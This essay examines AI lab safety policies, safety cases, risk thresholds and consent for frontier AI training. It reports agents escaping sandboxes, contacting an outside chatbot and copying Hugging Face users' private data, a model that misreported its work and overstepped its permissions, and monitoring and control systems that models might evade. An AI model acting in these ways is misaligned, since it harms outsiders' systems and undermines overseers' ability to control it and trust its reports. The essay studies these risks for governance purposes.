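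By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said it would combine its safeguards for training and deployment and give more consideration to the environments models operate in.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, relies on roadmaps for future safety work and on risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. A risk report can show outsiders how the company reasons, but publishing one does not oblige the company to stop anything.

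The forum post *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* compares the policies as they stood a year earlier. At that time, Anthropic planned to refer high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a Google DeepMind model reached an "alert threshold" in testing, the company would draw up a response plan for senior bodies such as the AGI Safety Council to review and approve. These bodies are also internal, so all three companies approved their own risks.

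### Severe harm has a number, but its probability does not

The definition of severe harm in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from hacking, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, but it sets no maximum acceptable probability for any of them.

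Laboratory staff compare a model's test results with descriptions of what a more dangerous model could do. They add a safety margin, and may treat a model as belonging to a higher tier if they cannot rule that out. The final decision is what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic's 2025 policy also stated its standard in words rather than as a number, requiring the company in some cases to show that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels".

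People can disagree widely about what is acceptable. Suppose a company carries out 100 risky training runs, and its approvers accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe incident in each. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such incident is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 1%

If other approvers accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 per run, the overall chance is about 9.5%. Both groups could honestly call each run acceptably safe, and neither would break a rule that sets no numerical limit.

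A numerical limit is hard to apply because nobody can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance directly, and the calculation may rest on a false assumption, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warned. A company under pressure to start a run could also adjust its estimate until it fell below the limit. But outsiders could at least check the assumptions behind a stated estimate, which they cannot do when a company judges the risk without one.

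### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 update allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective.

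The argument for this clause is that withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. That makes some sense for misuse by customers, but much less for a dangerous training run, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own sandbox safer.

The clause could also let standards fall far without anyone breaking it. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, OpenAI's scored 90, and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 40. OpenAI could lower its score to 41 and still be more protective than its rival. It would then have to argue that the change added little to the total risk, which would be easier the more dangerous the rival's model was.

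Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic can argue that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it. But if two equally advanced companies had this rule, neither would have to pause, even though companies are most tempted to cut corners when they are level with each other.

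The rule also requires someone to judge who is ahead. In late September 2026, thezvi argued in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic had a clear edge with Claude Opus 5.5. He suggested that it release no new model at the Opus or Mythos level until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI or another company caught up. Anthropic later took the smaller step of delaying pretraining by six weeks.

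### What does a safety case contain?

A rule that a risk must be acceptable works only if the reasoning behind each approval is sound. In a safety case, a developer sets out that reasoning so that others can examine it. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since used them.

A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the developer wants to establish, for example, that a training run will not harm outsiders. The evidence consists of facts, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

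Developers can easily leave out the argument that connects test results to a claim of safety. A low score on a hacking test is evidence, but it does not establish that a model is harmless. The developer still has to argue that the test covered the relevant skills, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that further training will not soon raise it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found a published example in which the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rested on evidence without an argument connecting them.

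Most work on AI safety cases has been about whether to release a model. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

### A safety case for an invented training run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model by RL for six weeks on programming tasks. The model will use a command line inside a sandbox. The developer's main claim is that the run is acceptably unlikely to harm outsiders, and it supports this with three smaller claims:

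| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model will not try to leave the sandbox | Earlier training did not reward such attempts, and the model did not make them when it had the chance | Training records and behavioural tests |
| The sandbox will hold if the model does try | Two separate barriers would both have to fail | Attacks on the sandbox by the developer's strongest existing model |
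| Staff will stop an escape before it does harm | Monitors raise the alarm quickly, and the stop command does not depend on the model's cooperation | Staged escapes and timed drills |

The developer estimates a 20% chance that the model tries to leave. If it tries, the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing. If the sandbox fails, there is a 10% chance that staff react too late. The chance of harm is then

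0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

The claim about what the model will try to do is the most likely to fail. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, developers cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, so they test it in more limited settings, and how well the results carry over is still a central research question. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. The results are still some evidence, since OpenAI found that models with better scores on one such test also tended to behave better in real use.

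RL also makes the risk harder to judge, because the run is meant to change the model. By the fifth week, the laboratory has a different model from the one it tested before the run. If the new version is certain to try to leave the sandbox, the chance of harm rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000.

The claims may also fail together. A model capable enough to get through both barriers may also be good at avoiding monitors. If the chance of a late reaction after an escape is 50% instead of 10%, the full risk is 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. That is 25 times the original estimate, even though the sandbox is as strong as the developer believed.

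A cautious developer would therefore want the case to hold even if the model tried to escape, repeat the tests on snapshots taken during the run, and decide in advance which results would make it stop the run. OpenAI similarly tracks signs of misalignment throughout RL and uses them when deciding whether to continue or modify the training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. These questions cover the models' behaviour and part of the monitoring. Even if Apollo found nothing wrong, OpenAI would need separate evidence that its sandboxes can contain the models.

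### Are AI companies borrowing only the name?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the name "safety case" but not enough of the method. Engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most work on AI safety cases concentrates on release.

The case that an aircraft engine is safe rests on the careful decisions engineers made throughout its design, as well as on the tests at the end. Many AI safety cases instead rest on the developer's failure to find dangerous behaviour in a finished model, which does not by itself show that the model is safe.

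The criticism also applies to the reasons for using safety cases at all. AI researchers recommend the method because it has worked in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that AI companies can't rely on this record if they leave out the practices that produced it. The result could be "paper safety", where a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made.

Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from the AI researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases distort people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue that its system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues answer that preparing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development, which should discourage this. Whether it does in an AI company probably depends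 on whether the people who write the case lose anything by reporting bad news.

AI developers partly accept the comparison with aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI says that making them as rigorous as those in the two older industries is difficult because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing from known physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory for predicting what a model will do after another month of reinforcement learning.

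This explains why AI developers cannot yet produce the same evidence, but it does not excuse starting late. Feakins and colleagues give examples of earlier decisions that do not require such a theory. A company can leave information about weapons out of the pretraining data. Before building a new kind of model, its managers can ask whether the design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also question work that treats a company's safety culture as relevant only to weaker systems, since a more powerful and less understood model seems to need a more careful organisation.

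### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In the September document, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. This goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development only for Critical models.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures developers should take. They should clean their training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit a test. They should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a rate at which further work must stop. They should also hide models' written reasoning from the automatic graders that score answers, so that models do not learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.

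For containment, OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox repeatedly with snapshots from frontier training runs, after analysing whether that is safe. This is another risky experiment, since it gives a model the task of finding a way out. But it allows the developer to find and fix weaknesses before a model exploits them unasked. OpenAI also wants records that nobody can edit afterwards, and an alarm that pauses a run automatically.

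The guidelines also call for named approvers, a record of dissent, a statement of the residual risk, and people with the power to pause a run. These measures could have helped after the June alert, because a named approver would have had a clear reason to ask what staff knew about the agents' message board. A record of dissent is less useful if only the people who overruled the objection read it.

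The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only RL, not internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues had criticised other AI researchers for dividing safety cases in this way, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at the next. For example, a model that learned to cheat during RL keeps cheating when the company uses it in its daily work.

By November OpenAI had turned part of this into a requirement. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that staff must link every research job involving agents to an approved safety case. This prevents teams from starting such jobs without a safety case, but it doesn't guarantee that the safety case is good. A company with many jobs could approve safety cases as a matter of routine, which is the "paper safety" that engineers fear.

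### The gates between research and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI uses four layers of protection at every stage: alignment training, secure sandboxes, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring and response.

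OpenAI emphasises different safety measures at different stages. During research, it relies mainly on containment, because the model may not have completed its safety training. Before and during internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. After public release, it also has to protect against misuse by a very large number of people.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without access to the live internet, which it considers the most responsible choice given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure. The company has evidently changed its mind about the compromise behind its package store.

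OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the replacement as an "offline world". Before resuming its paused work, the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers. They still found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. These results are a good reason to test a barrier before relying on it, and they cast doubt on the invented safety case above, where the developer put the chance of a sandbox failure at only 1%. OpenAI accepts that it cannot guarantee its barriers will hold against more capable models.

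Working offline also has a disadvantage. Customers will use the released model on the live internet, in situations that its training could only imitate. OpenAI carries out the review before internal deployment itself, and therefore has to judge how the model will behave in a setting where it has never run. If OpenAI wrongly passes a model, that model may gain access to the company's own systems.

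### How the rules compare with the decisions

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or delayed work:

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused RL on models it meant to release | Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Delayed research; extra computing for monitoring |
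| OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run | Same as above | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs about alignment and safeguards | Delay of unclear length |
| OpenAI paused training, testing and other work with tools on its most capable models | A training agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | 11 days | Completed investigation and better protection | 11 days of paused work |
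| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overstepping in internal tests | Permanent for that version | None, but OpenAI hoped to train the base model again | One planned release |
| Anthropic stopped its hacking tests | Start of its search for break-ins, two days after OpenAI's disclosure | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments | Unclear | Several weeks | Unclear | Unclear |

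An RL environment is the set of tasks and tools with which a model trains. Anthropic reported that pause on 31 August.

OpenAI's public pause in August was expensive. The company said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity being monitored. Many jobs stayed paused after the two weeks were over because their environments did not yet meet the new standard, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to secure environments first.

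The Preparedness Framework supports this pause, since Astra might have been Critical and OpenAI would then have needed safeguards during development. The framework explains the later decisions less well. Contacting a chatbot does not show that an agent is Critical, and deception towards users is not one of the framework's three fields, so OpenAI did more than the framework required in both cases.

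That is to the company's credit, but if leaders can stop work for reasons outside the written rules, outsiders cannot use those rules to predict when they will stop next. OpenAI also said it wanted more evidence of alignment before it continued its largest run, but its August announcement did not specify a test score or other result that would be enough.

The September incident showed that a rule can fail even when monitoring works. OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's behaviour, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If this was one of the most severe alerts, the shutdown took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule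 allowed.

OpenAI responded with Control Room, a central system that must approve every request a research job makes to a model. Control Room cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop it, which makes a decision to stop much faster to carry out. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests, so jobs stop rather than continue unsupervised. It does not help staff who can't decide whether to stop a job, although OpenAI now also pauses a run automatically if its monitoring finds that a model has reached the live internet.

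The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra involved both safety and product quality. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when this might be unsafe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

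If Altman is right, a company with no special concern for outsiders might have made the same choice, since customers dislike an assistant that lies to them. Shelving the model is therefore weaker evidence of caution than the training pauses, which delayed OpenAI's research without benefiting customers. The loss was also temporary, since OpenAI had published safety reports for GPT-6.2 by December.

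### Dissent inside OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay that thezvi quotes, he argued that the industry needs to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture.

Robinson wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human mistake could not lead to disaster. He said this need was new, because the latest systems were far more dangerous than those of six months earlier. As far as he knew, none of the OpenAI colleagues he had met had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. This is one employee's recollection, but it fits the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers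 have adopted the terms of safety engineering without enough of its practices.

OpenAI employees replied as individuals. Joshua Achiam called Robinson's central criticism "substantial and correct". He said practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents, and that every organisation had to improve.

The resignation also reopened the argument about learning by release. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said he regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thought developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but he objected to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up sales without speeding up learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon replied that learning by release had been a massive success, and that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, people would have learned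 this from the releases.

Brundage's distinction also applies to pre-release experiments, such as the hacking tests that OpenAI restarted in July despite earlier warnings. Roon's defence holds for failures nobody had seen before, but it does not justify repeating an experiment before fixing a failure the experiment has already revealed.

Other complaints about the company's culture are harder to assess. thezvi writes that in the same week OpenAI felt forced to fire three safety researchers, but the firings alone do not show that the company punished them for dissent. ITPro reports that in November California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development before safety and accountability. The pauses are evidence against the broadest form of that allegation. thezvi considers Anthropic's safety culture much stronger, but says some staff there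 also expect to muddle through because they think they are better at running things than their rivals.

Robinson also wrote that before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers need to find out how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching. He later said on *The Ezra Klein Show* that the difficulty was that "we don't know how", not a lack of money or effort. Engineers from aviation or nuclear power could help OpenAI design better barriers, alarms and stop procedures, but they could not yet give it good evidence that a model won't try to get past these safeguards.

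## What risk may be imposed on people who have not agreed to it?

A developer that cannot show its agents will stay within their limits risks other people's systems as well as its own. In July 2026 OpenAI decided when to run its hacking tests, what to connect them to and when to restart them. It also stood to gain the most, since the results would help it build and sell its next models. Hugging Face and its users had no say in these decisions, but OpenAI's agents copied their private data.

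Some risk to strangers is unavoidable. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off events that end in a global catastrophe. A rule against ever endangering people without their permission would forbid almost everything. A workable rule has to allow some risks and forbid others, and the rules usually proposed give different answers about the same experiment.

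### One invented test, judged by three standards

Suppose a developer wants to measure the hacking ability of an unreleased agent with its filters off. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent escapes its sandbox and disables the computers of a hospital group with 10,000 patients, which would kill five of them. On average, the test causes 0.005 deaths. The developer expects to prevent 0.05 deaths by fixing what it finds before release.

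One standard permits an experiment if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. The invented test easily passes, since it should save ten times as many people as it kills. But a patient who dies gets nothing from the lives saved elsewhere. The developer also estimates the benefit, and if it may count its own profit, a large enough profit could outweigh many deaths.

Another standard limits the risk to any one person, whatever the benefit to others. In a single test, each patient's chance of dying is 0.001 × 5/10,000, or 1 in 2 million. Whether that is too high depends on the limit and on how often the developer repeats the test.

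The remaining standard requires that the people exposed to the risk agree to it, either directly or through an institution that represents them, such as a parliament or a regulator. Nobody has asked the patients or anyone acting for them, so the experiment does not meet this standard, however small the risk. A real developer could hardly ask the people exposed directly, because it would not know in advance whose systems its agent might reach.

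### Numerical limits from other industries

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, divides risks into three regions. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident could happen, traces the three regions to the agency's 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

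The limits apply to one person's risk of death in a year. According to the consultancy Risktec, hazardous industries generally set the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower limit at 1 in a million for both. HSE chose the figure for workers because it roughly matched the risk already present in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The limit therefore reflects the risk society tolerated in its most dangerous jobs, which does not make it fair. Most jobs are far safer, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives a British worker's yearly risk of a fatal accident as less than 1 in 100,000.

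One reason to set a stricter risk limit for the public than for workers is that workers choose their jobs and are paid for them. By the same reasoning, an AI company could expose its own staff to somewhat more risk than outsiders.

The invented test falls into a different region depending on how often the developer runs it:

| Tests a year | Each patient's yearly risk of death | Region |
|---|---|---|
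| 1 | 1 in 2 million | Broadly acceptable |
| 12 | About 1 in 170,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 300 | About 1 in 6,700 | Unacceptable |

The table assumes that every test exposes the same patients. If every test also brought the same benefit, comparing benefit with harm would justify all 300, because the total benefit would still be ten times the total harm. Under a fixed limit, the developer has to stop once the patients' total risk reaches that limit.

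*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that in the middle region, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Suppose a second barrier costs $200,000 a year and cuts the chance of an escape from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. It would prevent 0.004 deaths per test, or 0.048 a year with 12 tests. If preventing a death is worth $2 million, that benefit is worth $96,000 a year. The barrier would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but a cost about twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the developer would probably have to install it. At 300 tests a year, the developer would have to reduce the risk or run fewer tests, whatever the cost. The barrier would lower each patient's risk to about 1 in 33,000, which is back in the middle region.

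Critics of the ALARP rule say it is vague, encourages excessive caution and reduces innovation. Under the rule, HSE expects companies to count the risk to the public as well as to their staff, but only from hazards that can reasonably be foreseen to cause harm. Before July 2026 an AI developer might have argued that nobody could foresee hundreds of test agents attacking another company together, but that argument is much harder to make since the attack on Hugging Face.

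A limit on each person's risk is also a poor guide to catastrophes. If a training run has a one in a million chance of killing everyone on Earth, each person's risk is only one in a million, on the border of the broadly acceptable region. But with 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Häggström makes this calculation for a model release with the same chance of disaster.

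Regulators therefore often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The strictest limit is 100,000 times lower than the most lenient, so an AI regulator has no standard figure to copy.

### How could numerical limits apply to AI?

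Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI describe two ways a company could use a risk limit. It could estimate the risk of a training run and add safety measures until the estimate was within the limit. It could also use the limit to decide which abilities in a model should trigger which safeguards.

For the second use, the company first chooses a maximum risk, for instance of deaths from biological attacks. It then identifies how a model's abilities could lead to such deaths, and uses this to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the maximum without added safeguards. Staff can then test new models for that ability, which is much easier to measure than the risk itself.

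A limit on the probability of severe harm would fill a gap in OpenAI's policy, which states how many deaths count as severe harm but not how probable they may be. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. To stop the company from lowering the estimate instead, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check it, or that the company ask separate assessors about each step towards a disaster, so that no single assessor produces the final number.

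The paper argues that current estimates are not good enough to settle a decision. AI developers have little data from past incidents, so they depend on models of how harm might occur and on expert opinion. Both are unreliable for rare catastrophes and for dangers that nobody has thought of. Researchers also understand little about why AI systems fail. The relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. The paper therefore recommends that a risk limit inform the decision without determining it. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the run.

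Under US aviation rules, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Showing that a system meets such a strict limit requires a lot of evidence. Aviation has good statistics, but AI developers have nothing comparable. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records and calculated a rate of break-ins per test run, but that rate is little help in estimating deaths. An estimate may also rest on a flawed safety argument, and that possibility can matter more than the calculated risk.

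Even with better estimates, someone would have to decide what the limit covers. US regulators once capped each of three dangers from a rocket launch at 30 in a million, and later replaced these caps with a limit of about 1 in 10,000 for all three together. If ten AI developers could each use up a limit of 1 in 10,000, the public could face a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues also warn against letting a company count only the risk it adds to what its rivals are expected to create. Each company might then act recklessly because it expected the others to.

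Deciding how high to set the limit is harder still. Shipping regulators borrowed aviation's ratio between benefits and deaths, and measured the benefits by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would leave out many of AI's possible benefits, such as scientific advances. It would also allow the best-selling product to impose the most risk. They encourage companies to experiment with limits, but think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set them.

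### Consent when everyone is exposed

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares an AI company to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the whole family in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but Häggström wrote in August 2025, shortly before the release of GPT-5, that OpenAI's chief executive had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people. Häggström writes mainly about the release of new models, but he adds that companies should not assume internal testing is safe either, since a model could manipulate its testers.

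Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the "Faust parameter", the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. Aaronson would accept 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He acknowledges that this estimate is a personal judgement, and he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small. He doesn't rest his case on the expected number of deaths, because decision theorists still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

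Häggström also warns against applying such a figure to each model separately. If every release had an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of at least one such disaster in 35 releases would be

1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>35</sup> ≈ 51%

The same is true of training runs. A tolerable level of risk for humanity therefore has to apply to all the companies combined, and no company can tell from its own work alone whether it is keeping to that level.

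Each patient can refuse a medical treatment, but almost no large engineering project could go ahead if everyone affected had the same right. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that consent should not be called informed consent unless each person can opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not fit AI development, but that AI companies still need democratic consent from the population as a whole. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he thought neither condition had been met.

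Few technologies have passed such a demanding test. The test also leaves out most of the people at risk, because American voters cannot consent on behalf of people abroad, and an escaped agent could do damage in any country. Häggström mentions polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race towards superintelligence. The polls are some evidence that they would refuse consent, but people who want to slow the race might still accept a particular experiment.

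Britain tried something less demanding with nuclear power. HSE recounts that Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. People living near a power station could then learn what risk the authorities proposed to accept, though they had no personal veto. Before starting a training run, an AI developer could likewise publish the risk it is willing to take. In 2026 outsiders mostly learned about the risk after an incident.

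### Three precedents

Physicists, doctors and virologists have all faced the question of whether to run a dangerous experiment. Their reviews gave outsiders very different amounts of protection:

| Experiment | What reviewers examined | Who reviewed it | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, 1945 | Whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere | Physicists inside the weapons project | The project's leaders and the US government |
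| Human challenge trial | Danger to volunteers and the value of the results | A research ethics committee | The committee and each volunteer |
| US-funded gain-of-function research, 2026 policy | Whether the work could make a biological agent dangerously worse | The research institution and an independent federal body | The funding agency |

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists could not rule out that the explosion would start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and, in the worst case, end life on Earth. Häggström says three of them examined the problem and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report, dated 1946, by calling further work "highly desirable". Because the project was secret, the people whose lives were at stake could not object. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023, when the company called in its own report for more research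 into whether the model could replicate itself.

The physicists' main question was whether the nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists now know that it could not have. AI developers have to consider many ways a model could cause harm, without a theory that could rule them out, and they take the risk again with each new model. The nuclear test was also a wartime government project, whereas AI companies compete for customers. But most AI experiments risk far less than all life on Earth.

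In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. In 2021, a team led by Imperial College London exposed 36 healthy young adults to the virus that causes COVID-19 and kept them in quarantine. An ethics committee must approve such trials, and volunteers learn about the risks before they agree. Of the three precedents, this one comes closest to real consent, because the people in most danger have chosen to take part.

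Unlike participants in a challenge trial, the people an escaped agent would harm have not volunteered. They are more like the public outside the trial's quarantine unit, whom the researchers have to protect from infection. A developer could imitate a challenge trial by recruiting organisations that agree to let agents attack machines set aside for the test. Many software companies already invite human hackers to look for flaws under agreed rules. Recruiting organisations in this way would make tests more realistic without using strangers' systems, as long as the agents stayed on the agreed machines.

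The dispute over gain-of-function research became public in late 2011, when it centred on experiments that made H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. Anthony Fauci, who then led the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, argued in 2012 that the knowledge was worth the risk because a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, replies that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments began, and that the experiments could not have predicted the next pandemic. Wain-Hobson writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns on risky virus research. His first complaint applies equally to an AI developer that defends an experiment by pointing to its expected lessons but did not estimate them beforehand.

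US policy has since become much stricter. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term covers work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. If a project could have such an outcome, an independent body must first check that it falls outside the ban.

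Scientists who find that their work may fall under the policy must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy sets no numerical threshold for likelihood. It covers outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood" and leaves out those they consider possible but highly unlikely.

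The National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on 28 July, kept projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the new rules and the review body were in place. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, there were 40 such projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall feared that it would discourage all research on infectious diseases.

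A similar rule for AI would miss most of the experiments that matter. The policy is mainly a condition of federal funding and only encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt equivalent checks, and frontier AI companies could pay for their own training runs. Biologists can also list the changes that make a pathogen more dangerous, whereas the programming skill that makes an AI agent useful also helps it break into software, so a rule against building the dangerous ability might effectively ban the product.

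The White House's life sciences policy allows purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a government group will monitor AI's use in biology. Local people get little say, because the policy encourages institutions to include them on review panels but does not require it.

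### Should developers pay for damage or guarantee against it?

OpenAI's repeated incidents in 2026 led to a dispute about whether a company may knowingly risk harming outsiders if it pays for the damage. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, said OpenAI's position was that its reinforcement learning must go ahead and that it would try to minimise incidents. Heelan thought training should go ahead only with a guarantee that it would not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that it was up to the company to work out how to give that guarantee and still train well.

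thezvi replied that the right amount of expected damage is, in important senses, not zero. He would accept some interference if the damage was bounded, OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it, and OpenAI did pay. He thought the case might be very different if the damage was unbounded, for example if an experiment could wreck the internet.

The argument for payment is strongest when outsiders lose only money. Suppose an experiment has a 1% chance of causing $5 million in damage. A company that must pay for the damage faces an expected cost of $50,000, so it has a reason to buy a better barrier, or to cancel the experiment if the results are worth less than $50,000. Heelan's rule would forbid the experiment even if the results were worth $50 million and the company could repay every victim in full.

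Payment works less well as the possible damage grows. Suppose an experiment has a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and the company running it is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 million, but the company can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is $1 million. Outsiders bear the other $9 million. The experiment fails thezvi's condition that the company must be able to pay.

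Money cannot repair some harms, even when the company can afford to pay for them. Compensation for a death goes to someone other than the person who died, and no payment makes leaked medical records secret again. People also cannot claim for a loss they do not know about. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed that Claude had broken into their systems. A duty to pay would therefore have to include a duty to look for victims.

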